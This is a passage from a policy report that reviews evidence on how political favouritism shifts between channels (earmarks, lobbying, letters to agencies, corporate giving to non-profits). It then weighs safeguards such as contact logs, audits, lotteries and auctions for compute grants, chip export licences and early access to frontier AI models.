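Influence over how officials draft criteria is hard to observe, but American highway funding shows how favours can persist in a published formula. Congress used to direct money to named local projects through "earmarks". The 2005 highway law contained more than $20 billion of them over five years. Congress stopped adding earmarks to its laws in 2011.

McLaughlin (2023), in *Institutional earmarks*, found that states were still receiving extra highway money in 2020 because of earmarks that members of Congress had won for them in 2005, many for projects the states had long since finished. Before 2009, each state's share of highway money depended largely on current data, such as its road use and traffic deaths. Later laws gave each state the same share as the year before, and those shares included the earmarks.

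McLaughlin calculated what each state would have received if Congress had kept updating the 2005 formula. Between 2010 and 2020, states with more earmarks gained more relative to that amount. An otherwise average state with earmarks making up 16.7 per cent of its 2009 highway money gained about 7 cents for each dollar that an updated formula would have given it, while one with 8.9 per cent gained about 4 cents. That difference was worth roughly $25.5 million to an average state in 2020.

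The relationship was statistically significant in one of McLaughlin's two main measures. It did not appear between 2005 and 2009, when the formula still used current data, so other differences between the states are less likely to explain it. But that period was short, and McLaughlin did not claim to have proved a causal link.

A formula can be public, numerical and easy to apply and still preserve earlier favours, as happened with the earmarks that members won in 2005. Those members could not have known that the money would continue, so they had not shifted their efforts to influencing how a formula was drafted. A compute scheme that based new awards on past awards could also preserve earlier favours.

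### Priority areas in medical research

Politicians who cannot choose who wins research grants may still be able to choose which subjects are funded. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on panels of scientists to score proposals, and Congress rarely tells it to fund a particular institution. *Political influence behind the veil of peer review* (Hegde, 2009) covers 20 years of reports from the two congressional subcommittees that set the agency's budget. The House reports never named a recipient, and the Senate reports named one only twice. But both subcommittees regularly urged the NIH to support particular lines of research and work on particular diseases.

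Hegde theorised that members backed subjects in which institutions from their own states were likely to win grants. Using data on 8,310 recipients between 1984 and 2003, Hegde found that each additional member a state had on the House subcommittee was associated with 5.9 per cent more NIH money for institutions in that state. The figure was 8.8 per cent for public universities and 10.3 per cent for small businesses. In 2002 and 2003, about $1.7 billion of the $37 billion in awards appeared to reflect committee members' influence.

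The timing supports this explanation. Institutions received about 6 per cent more while they had a member on the subcommittee, and the increase disappeared when the member left. Six of the nine departures were due to death or retirement from public life, so changes in the institutions' needs probably did not cause them.

Other results make the finding look less secure. Hegde estimated a benefit of about 0.1 per cent for states with one member and 11 per cent for states with two, with wide margins of error. In members' own districts, where one might expect them to try hardest, the estimate was only 2.7 per cent and could have been due to chance. Hannum's *A Replication of "Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review"* (2016) re-examined the data and disputed the main finding. Hegde's *Reply to "A Replication of 'Political Influence Behind the Veil'"* (2016) rejected the criticism and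 accused Hannum of making the kind of error that replications should correct. Both the existence and the size of the effect are therefore uncertain.

Even if Hegde is right, the study shows that a second channel was in use, not that influence shifted into it. The NIH used peer review throughout the period, so nobody can compare members' behaviour before and after peer review was introduced.

The same channel exists in compute grants, because a minister can help a fusion laboratory by making fusion a priority area and leaving the rest to honest reviewers. But the laboratory would share the benefit with its competitors. If ten similar laboratories work on fusion, the one that wants the priority does all the lobbying and gets about a tenth of the gain. This makes influence over priority areas a poor substitute for a direct favour, except in fields with only one or two strong applicants.

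### Letters, calls and exemptions

From 2007, members of Congress had to put their names to each earmark they requested and sign a statement about conflicts of interest. When this disclosure did not satisfy critics, Congress banned earmarks altogether. Members still wanted money for their districts, so they asked the agencies for it. *Exit Earmarks, Enter Lettermarks* (Mills and Kalaf-Hughes, 2017) describes how members could get money for a general programme into a spending law and then write to the agency in charge, asking it to fund a project in their districts.

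Some of these letters may have helped. Under a federal programme that subsidises air services for small communities, a letter from one member made little difference to a community's chances, but letters from several members raised them by almost 25 per cent. However, members may have joined forces mostly behind applications that would have done well anyway. Members who opposed public spending could also use letters to seek it. Michele Bachmann, a prominent critic of the size of government, asked the transportation secretary for a $750,000 air-service grant within months of the ban.

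Members of Congress also sought exemptions. When budget cuts forced the Federal Aviation Administration to plan to close air traffic control towers, it spared 24 of them "in the national interest". Mills, Kalaf-Hughes and MacDonald (2015), in *Agency policy preferences, congressional letter-marking and the allocation of distributive policy benefits*, studied the letters that members wrote in support of their local towers. They concluded that members had less influence than under earmarking. This fits the model, in which people who lose their most effective means of influence turn to a weaker one and recover only part of the influence they had.

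The letters are only partial evidence of a shift, because members were already writing them before the ban. Three agencies had received more than 1,500 letters asking for money from the economic stimulus programme, according to an investigation published in October 2010. Nobody seems to have counted letters about the same programme before and after the ban, which would show how much of the letter-writing was new.

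Members of Congress are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so Mills and Kalaf-Hughes got the letters by asking agencies for their logs of congressional correspondence. Members could also telephone agencies, a practice known as "phonemarking", which leaves no letter to request. If people respond to publicity by choosing channels that leave fewer records, studies based on records will understate displacement.

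### Former officials who do not register

A company can hire a former official who knows the people making a decision. American lobbyists have to register only if they are paid, contact officials more than once, and spend at least 20 per cent of their working time for a client on lobbying. People who say they spend less can call themselves strategic advisers and report nothing. *Shadow lobbyists and the revolving door* (LaPira, 2013) found that 52 per cent of about 1,600 registered lobbyists had worked for the federal government. These former federal employees had more varied clients than other lobbyists and covered more issues, which suggests that clients were paying more for access than for expertise.

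In 2007 Congress tightened the lobbying rules, requiring lobbyists to report every three months instead of every six, and former members and senior staff to wait one or two years before contacting certain former colleagues. Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, had already shown that a former politician could join a firm with a lobbying business without registering as a lobbyist. After he became a policy adviser at one, its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005.

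To find out whether unregistered lobbying was common, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, traced former members and staff of Congress who joined lobbying firms without registering. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent after it hired one of them. Hiring unregistered employees without experience in Congress had no comparable effect. The increase was about as large as for a typical registered lobbyist, which suggests that the former members and staff spent at least a fifth of their time lobbying.

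The number of these "shadow lobbyists" grew particularly from 2008, and CAGE Research Centre (2023) suggested that the 2007 law might be why. This is some of the better evidence of a shift, since it compares the same channel before and after a reform. But the law introduced waiting periods as well as more frequent disclosure, so the growth may be a response to the waiting periods rather than to disclosure. President Obama's 2009 restrictions on hiring former lobbyists gave people another reason to avoid registering.

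d'Este and colleagues attributed about 5 per cent of the growth in lobbying revenue to shadow lobbyists and 24 per cent to former congressional officials who had registered. Most of the growth linked to former officials therefore came from registered lobbyists, whose role was visible, at least among the firms in this study.

In the slides *Shadow Lobbyists*, Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas used a random sample from a commercial directory for 2012 to estimate how many people lobby without reporting it. Of the 285 people they classed as lobbyists, 149 (52 per cent) had disclosed no lobbying that year. LaPira, in *Estimating the Size & Nature of the Lobbying Industry in Washington*, put total lobbying spending at $6.7 billion, compared with $3.3 billion disclosed. This assumes that undisclosed lobbyists cost as much as disclosed ones, about $268,000 each. If they cost half as much, the total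 would be nearer $4.9 billion.

The sample covers a single year, so it cannot show whether disclosure rules drove lobbyists off the register. About 41 per cent of the former officials in it did not disclose any lobbying, a lower share than among lobbyists who had never worked for the government. This casts some doubt on the idea that former officials are especially likely to hide their lobbying.

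Departures from the register have also been hard to count. HuffPost's *Obama's Anti-Lobbyist Policies Not Pushing Lobbying Underground After All* (2010) reported that campaigners had corrected an earlier count, partly because the official forms had no box for lobbyists to tick when they stopped work. In their new report, the campaigners called the data "far from conclusive" about why people had left.

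### Gifts to organisations that comment on rules

American agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite comments before making it final. Officials may give more weight to a comment from a non-profit than to one from a company with money at stake. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) uses comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 to examine whether companies take advantage of this by funding non-profits.

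A non-profit that received at least $5,000 from a company's foundation was 76 per cent more likely to comment within a year on a rule that the company had also commented on, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth. Its comments also tended to resemble the company's. When a company's recent grantees commented on the same rule as the company, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written. Bertrand and colleagues pointed out that officials may not know about the financial tie, because such grants are legal but hard to trace.

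The organisations may have been sincere, since a company could choose non-profits that already agree with it, and a grant may simply give them the staff to write a comment. The researchers allowed for similar interests between donors and grantees, and still found a large effect. Even if the comments are sincere, an agency that reads ten paid for by one side gets a distorted impression of how opinion is divided.

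*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would equal 35 per cent of federal lobbying spending, and 2.5 times what companies' political action committees contribute each year.

These studies show companies using a second channel, but they do not show that companies turned to it because another had become more visible. They also describe a risk in consulting on draft criteria, which lets outsiders object but also lets companies fund supporters. The US government avoided that risk with its January 2026 chip rule by not inviting comments, which left influence over the draft to companies that could speak to officials directly.

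None of the studies in these fields isolates how a requirement to publish criteria affects where influence goes. The Wisconsin spending and the growth in shadow lobbyists come closest to showing a shift, but both followed restrictions on what people could do. It is therefore reasonable to expect some influence to move elsewhere when a government publishes its criteria, but not to assume that all of it will.

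### Lobbying by chip and AI companies

Nvidia has spent much more on lobbying since 2025. The data company Legis1 put Nvidia's federal lobbying at more than $1.7 million in the first half of that year, compared with $350,000 a year earlier. In the fourth quarter it spent about $1.44 million, according to Quiver Quantitative. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that AI and semiconductor companies had generally raised their spending in the third quarter, though the largest technology companies still spent more. Meta spent $5.8 million that quarter.

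By the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia's lobbying spending had fallen to $1.25 million. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, 26 per cent more than in the previous quarter, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

These three figures are too few to show whether published conditions pushed Nvidia into lobbying over rules. Its spending rose sharply before the January 2026 rule and was lower in the second quarter after it, the opposite of what one would expect from such a shift. But much else changed at the same time, including the government's willingness to allow sales to China.

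The disclosures also do not separate the two channels in the model. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Nvidia listed two bills, which are attempts to change the rules. It also listed the "implementation" of export controls, which could mean the general terms of licences or a particular application. A researcher would need to know how much of the money was spent on each channel.

Lobbying over the proposed GAIN AI Act is one clear case of influence over rules. The act would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Lawmakers left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a major lobbying win for Nvidia. The win was incomplete, because the January rule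 required exporters to show that sales to China would not delay American orders. The case also does not show that lobbying moved from individual licences to the rules, since Nvidia had reason to oppose the bill however officials handled those licences.

Spending figures may miss the most effective channel, personal access to the president. A chief executive's conversation with him costs almost nothing and could matter more than a year of registered lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described White House visits and flattery as part of the technology companies' approach, alongside record spending. Jensen Huang's closeness to Trump before the H200 decision is the obvious example, although it is impossible to say how Trump would have decided without it.

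### When a payment becomes part of the rules

A government can also bring payments into the open by making them a condition of approval. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the weaker chips they could then sell to China. That December Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 and set the government's share at 25 per cent. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. A 25 per cent share of that is $600 million, about 500 times what Nvidia spent on registered lobbying in the second quarter of the year.

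A uniform charge like this is not favouritism in itself. Unlike a bribe, it goes to the public, and anyone can check the rate. If companies previously competed by making private offers to officials, replacing those offers with a fixed charge would probably reduce favouritism.

The 25 per cent share removes bargaining over the price of a licence, but paying it does not guarantee one. Officials still decide which buyers to approve and how many chips each can have, so an exporter has as much reason as before to seek a favour on those points.

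The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. Suppose officials are considering a sale worth $1 billion and judge that it would do $200 million worth of harm to national security, with no other public benefit. They should refuse if there is no charge, but the $250 million the government would collect from the charge outweighs the harm. The payment would then change a security decision without any applicant having used a connection.

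Whether this counts as favouritism depends on the scheme's stated purpose. Officials who approve the sale for the money depart from that purpose if it is to protect national security, but not if the government has added revenue as a stated purpose. Writing a payment into the rules can therefore legalise what would otherwise be a decision for sale. Doing so openly lets voters and legislators see the trade and object to it.

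Investment commitments leave more room for bargaining. In its May 2025 AI agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home. According to press reports, the Commerce Department approved an early set of Nvidia licences for the UAE that autumn, after the country had planned matching investment. A draft American rule of March 2026 would have made such commitments a general condition for large chip exports.

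A general rule has an advantage over separate deals, because other governments and companies would know what to offer and could compare their treatment. It would still favour buyers with money to invest over poorer ones with equally good security. That preference is legitimate if attracting investment is an announced aim, but it has little to do with keeping chips from people who should not have them.

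An investment is also much harder to measure than a share of revenue. Imagine two foreign companies that each want $1 billion of chips. The first promises to build a new $1 billion data centre in Ohio. The second offers $400 million for a project it had already planned and $600 million for a company owned by an official's friend. If the rule requires a dollar of new spending on data centres for every dollar of chips, only the first qualifies. If it requires a "satisfactory contribution to the American economy", the official can approve both, or only the second.

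Enforcement creates another opening for favouritism. Buyers may receive the chips within months but make the investment they promised over several years, so officials have to decide whether a delay is acceptable. They could favour a buyer by overlooking a broken promise long after the licence decision, when few people are still watching.

Precise terms would limit these favours, but they would also give companies more to gain from influencing the drafting. At the recent level of Nvidia's sales to China, lowering the government's share by one percentage point would save the company about $24 million a quarter, roughly 19 times what it spent on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

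## Additional safeguards: reasons, records, audits, lotteries and auctions

Published criteria still leave officials some discretion in applying them, and give companies a reason to influence the drafting. Governments can respond by requiring officials to explain and record what they do, or by using a lottery or an auction to make the final choice.

### Written reasons that a court can review

Britain's arms-export system shows how far judges will hold ministers to published criteria when national security is at stake. The Export Control Act 2002 requires ministers to publish the general principles they will follow in licensing. Under one of the eight criteria in the current version, from 2021, the government will refuse a licence if it finds a clear risk that the goods might help someone commit a serious violation of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners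 in war.

The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a pressure group, relied on an earlier version of this criterion to challenge licences for Saudi Arabia, which had led air strikes in Yemen since 2015. It lost in the High Court in 2017 but won on one point on appeal. According to the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Campaign Against the Arms Trade)* (2019), a summary of the ruling of 20 June, the government had never tried to determine whether the Saudi-led coalition had already broken the law. The judges held that it had to try, where possible, before it could rationally judge the risk of future violations. They rejected CAAT's other arguments and did not suspend any licences, but told the government to reconsider.

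The government promised the court that it would grant no new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen, but broke the promise within three months. Foreign Office staff noticed a possible breach on 9 September while analysing the trade department's quarterly licensing statistics, according to WorldECR's *UK government apologises for post-judgment exports to Saudi*. Liz Truss, then trade secretary, admitted two inadvertent breaches. A senior official from another ministry investigated, and Truss (2020) told Parliament that her department had introduced weekly meetings and closer senior oversight.

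Campaign Against Arms Trade's *Court of Appeal upholds ban on future arms sales to Saudi Arabia* (2019) reported that the court let the government appeal to the Supreme Court but refused to suspend its ruling in the meantime. The government dropped that appeal after it used a new method and reached the same conclusion as before. In July, Truss (2020) explained in *Trade Update* that officials had assessed the credible allegations about air strikes one by one and counted every "possible" violation as a real one. They found no pattern, and Truss decided that these were isolated incidents and that there was no clear risk. Licensing resumed about a year after it had stopped.

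CAAT sued again, and Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group, supported the case with evidence on 149 air strikes, according to Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court hands down judgment in challenge to lawfulness of UK arms*. This time the government had done the assessment, so CAAT mainly had to show that the government had acted irrationally. Popplewell and Henshaw (2023) dismissed the claim in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*.

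### The F-35 ruling and the limits of review

In the Saudi case ministers said they were following the criteria, but in September 2024 they openly departed from them. The business secretary suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, after the foreign secretary advised that a clear risk of serious violations was "the only conclusion available to him". But he exempted parts for F-35 fighter aircraft unless officials could identify them as going to Israel. Britain supplies these parts to a programme shared by eight countries, and Israel can draw spares from the common stock. Ministers argued that stopping the supply would disrupt the whole fleet and weaken NATO.

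Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception and lost. Males and Steyn (2025), in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)*, accepted that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. Judges may examine that reason closely in a routine immigration or benefits case, but they can rarely second-guess the government on sensitive questions of national security. Males and Steyn placed the F-35 decision at or very near the national security end of this range and gave the minister "a high degree of deference". They added that the issue was for ministers, who answer to Parliament, and not for the courts.

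The published criteria also allowed exceptions if ministers announced them to Parliament. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission for a further challenge. The court rejected two of the three remaining grounds because the minister had not claimed to be applying the criteria to the F-35 parts (*The King on the application of Al-Haq*, 2025).

None of these cases concerned favouritism, and in the F-35 case nobody disputed the officials' good faith. The cases suggest that a court can stop a minister who skips a step the criteria require, but is much less likely to stop one who gives a plausible security reason for a decision that happens to help a particular exporter. The minister in the F-35 case still had to state his reason in public, and the judgment quotes his officials' advice. When BIS approved chips for Tencent, it gave the public no reasons that anyone could dispute.

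Court review is also slow. CAAT's first victory came three and a half years after the decision it challenged, and Al-Haq's case took about 18 months to reach judgment. A British compute project lasts six months and an American model review takes up to 30 days, so a court would usually rule too late to help the applicant. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing from the usual court review, so a similar system there would probably need a new law.

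Internal appeals are faster. In Britain a senior official who took no part in the original refusal examines the case afresh. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that officials completed 91 appeals that year, in a median of 36 days, and overturned four refusals. Over three years they overturned 13 of 213, or 6 per cent. Either the first decisions were mostly sound or senior officials were reluctant to contradict their colleagues. Such appeals can protect a company that was refused a licence as a favour to its competitor, but they cannot correct a licence granted as a favour, because the company that received it will not appeal.

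Writing reasons takes staff time. Britain refused 508 standard licences in 2025 and issued about 10,500. If each explanation took an hour, explaining the refusals would take about 500 hours, and explaining every decision would occupy about seven full-time staff. Explaining decisions on the American chip licences would take very little time, since BIS had approved only 21 applications by May 2026.

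### Records of contacts

To address private lobbying, a contact log would list each meeting, call or message between officials and interested parties, with the date, the people involved, and the application or draft rule they discussed. In 2019, an inspector general found no such record in the steel programme.

The log should start when officials begin drafting the criteria. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly spoke to officials who were writing the chip export terms, and a log that began with the first licence application would have missed those conversations. The log should also cover contacts from people who want an application refused, and instructions from senior officials to speed up a case or look at it again. Otherwise a company could get around the log by having a minister put pressure on staff.

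It is easier to prove that an official broke a logging rule than that they did a favour. In the earlier example, an official gained 10 from a favour and faced an expected penalty of 1.5 when the ministry published only its criteria. Suppose the penalty for leaving a meeting out of the log is 20, and investigators have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the omission from diaries and telephone records. This adds 6 to the expected penalty, raising it to 7.5. That is enough to outweigh the gain from a favour worth 7, but not from the one worth 10.

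There is little direct evidence on whether logs reduce favouritism. Members of Congress could telephone agencies instead of writing, which suggests that a rule covering only letters and formal meetings would push contacts into private calls. Logging also takes time and may discourage useful technical conversations, such as those between a chip engineer and the official setting a memory limit. A ministry could limit this harm by immediately publishing the date, participants and subject of each conversation and keeping the technical details in a file for auditors.

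### Publishing recipients after a delay

Delayed publication can expose a pattern of favours once the commercial or security reasons for secrecy have weakened. Britain publishes export licensing decisions every quarter. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports 2,705 decisions on standard licences for January to March 2026, including 110 refusals. The figures came out on 27 August, nearly five months after the quarter ended.

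The breach of the promise on Saudi Arabia shows that routine figures can expose decisions that officials should not have made, including honest mistakes. Officials in another ministry noticed the breach first, so regular statistics also help governments check themselves. But the British figures group licences by destination and type of goods and do not name exporters, so they could reveal an unusually high number of approvals for one country but not favouritism towards one company.

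The total value of standard licences also fell, from £143 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, but these totals can mislead because exporters state the values themselves. The licensing office suspects that some ask for far more than they expect to ship, to avoid exceeding a limit. Chip exporters may do the same. If the request for Alibaba was inflated, the small share that BIS approved would understate how well Alibaba did.

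Fixing the publication date matters more than keeping the delay short, because it stops politicians from timing disclosures to suit themselves. A government could name chip buyers and quantities a year after each decision. For frontier models, it could name the trusted partners some months after general release, once they have had time to repair the flaws the model found, and withhold only names that would still help an attacker. Disclosures about compute grants need almost no delay.

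The drawback of waiting is that the recipient may already have benefited from a favour by the time anyone finds out. The official may have changed jobs, and a rejected start-up may have closed.

### Auditors and reviewers who can see secret files

An auditor can compare applications, scores and internal emails that a government cannot publish. Audits are best suited to finding favours that look normal from outside, such as an unexplained change to a score.

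An audit's chance of finding favouritism depends heavily on how many files the auditor reads. If one approval in ten was a favour, and the auditor recognises one favour in four from the file, then the auditor has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding a favour in each randomly chosen approval file. An audit of 30 such files has a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one favour, and an audit of 100 has a 92 per cent chance. For a scheme with only 21 approvals, the auditor should read every file, including the refusals.

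Audits depend on officials' records and auditors' independence. An American president can dismiss an inspector general, so audits are weakest when the favour comes from the president's own circle. Legislators are less exposed to that pressure, but the new annual report to Congress on export licences does not include officials' reasons or contacts.

When the criteria are classified, the reviewer needs a security clearance. British courts have a procedure for this, which they used in the Saudi and F-35 cases. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see the secret evidence and argue for the challenger in a closed hearing. The judges then give part of their reasoning in a closed judgment.

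In the F-35 case, Al-Haq argued that Britain could tell the programme's operators not to send British parts to Israel. The special advocate read the secret evidence and conceded that the programme's governing agreement made this impossible. The procedure let someone on Al-Haq's side test the government's account, but Al-Haq had to accept the result on trust, without seeing the agreement.

A small security-cleared panel could do similar work on the American review of frontier models. It could check whether the tests measure hacking ability, whether officials apply the same pass mark to every developer, and whether they approve connected partners more often than others. The panel would complement publishing the framework's procedures but not the contents of its tests. The main difficulty is finding members, since many people who understand these models well have worked for a developer or hope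 to. A panel that met privately with the same few companies for years could also become another channel for influence.

### Lotteries above a quality threshold

A lottery prevents officials from choosing between applicants who have passed a test. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used one since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Assessors decide whether each application is good enough, and a random draw picks the winners from those that are. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants*, the scheme was heavily oversubscribed and the academy wanted to reduce assessors' work and unconscious bias. In 2025–26 it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 per cent.

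*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that after four rounds of the British Academy's grant lottery trial, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying for and winning grants, and rejected applicants were more willing to accept the result. The academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025) also records greater diversity among applicants' institutions. The academy has extended the trial to 2028.

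The draw itself may not have caused the change in winners. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reported that Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke had analysed earlier rounds and found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. If so, the winners probably changed because different people applied, perhaps including some who had expected assessors to overlook them. The finding also suggests that the old method had not favoured particular institutions much, so the lottery had little favouritism of that kind to remove.

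These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and other things may have changed who applied. The British Academy warned in *Promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* that later rounds could turn out differently.

The threshold still gives assessors some power. Suppose half of all applicants pass it and 19 per cent of all applicants win a grant in the draw. An assessor who lifts a friend over the threshold then gives that friend a 38 per cent chance of a grant, whereas a high enough mark in an ordinary competition could have secured one. If 90 per cent of applicants passed, the friend's chance would be only 21 per cent, but more weak projects would win.

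In a lottery, good projects can lose to weaker ones. Suppose 20 proposals pass the threshold and ten can win. Half would produce 10 units of benefit each and the other half 6. Perfect judges would pick the better ten and get 100 units, while a draw would get 80 on average. But judges whose ten picks included only six of the better proposals would get 84, just 4 more than the draw. A lottery therefore makes most sense among proposals that reviewers struggle to rank, as with the middle tier of the British AI for Science call.

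Applicants can also raise their odds by submitting more applications. A university that enters three applications with a 38 per cent chance each has a 76 per cent chance of at least one award, and the AI for Science call sets no limit per university. The draw also needs to be verifiable, so the ministry could publish a numbered list of entrants and then pick the winners with a public random number that nobody in the ministry controls.

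### Auctions

American regulators used to hold hearings to compare rival applicants for radio spectrum licences, and in the 1980s they turned to lotteries for many mobile phone licences. Speculators entered in huge numbers, and many winners sold their licences to telephone companies. Since 1994 the regulators have mostly auctioned such licences. Compute grants should attract fewer speculators than those lotteries did, provided winners cannot resell their computing hours.

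In 2000 Britain auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile networks and raised £22.5 billion. Sweden awarded four that year through a judged contest, for very small fees. The winners promised to cover almost the whole population by the end of 2003, but none did, and one, Orange, gave up its plans. The contest rewarded promises that officials could not verify in advance, whereas a bidder in an auction has to pay what it offers.

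The former state monopoly, Telia, applied in the Swedish contest and lost, so the case does not show that judged contests always favour insiders. The British price shows how valuable a licence can be, which gives companies strong reason to seek influence over officials who give licences away.

An auction removes the need to judge who deserves to win, but someone still decides who may bid and on what terms. Britain reserved one of its five licences for a company new to the market. This brought in a competitor, but an official could use the same power to help a friend. Suppose a government auctions compute and adds 30 per cent to bids from start-ups. A start-up's bid of £60,000 would count as £78,000 and beat a larger company's bid of £75,000, so the official who decides which companies qualify as start-ups can decide the winner.

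The larger problem with auctions for AI is that ability to pay often has little to do with a scheme's purpose. University groups need subsidised compute because they cannot pay the market price, and the organisations that most need early access to a model may not be the richest. Auctions suit chip licences better, but only after the security review. If officials had approved ten buyers and set a limit on total exports, exporters could bid for shares of that limit. This would stop officials from favouring one company when dividing up the limit, but it would also give the government a financial reason to raise it.

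### Matching safeguards to the three AI decisions

Costs and risks differ too much between compute, chips and model access for one set of safeguards to suit all three. The table gives the most suitable form of each safeguard.

| Measure | Compute grants | Chip export licences | Early access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons and appeal | Reasons for any departure from the ranking; quick appeal on procedure | Reasons for approvals and refusals, with secret parts in a closed file; appeal to an official new to the case | Reasons to anyone refused; answer within days |
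| Contact log | From the choice of priority areas onwards | From the drafting of technical limits onwards, including objectors and senior officials | Contacts with developers and would-be partners, with sensitive names held back |
| Publication of recipients | With the results, including hours awarded | Buyers and quantities after a year | Most partners some months after general release |
| Audit | Random sample of files, including losers | Every file while numbers are small | Every name cleared or refused |
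| Review by a cleared body | Rarely needed | Intelligence used to justify a decision | Tests, pass marks and partner selection |
| Lottery | Good fit for proposals of similar quality | Unsuitable for security decisions | Only between equally urgent applicants when places are short |
| Auction | Poor fit for subsidised research; possible for spare commercial capacity | Possible for dividing a fixed limit after security review | Poor fit, because need matters more than money |
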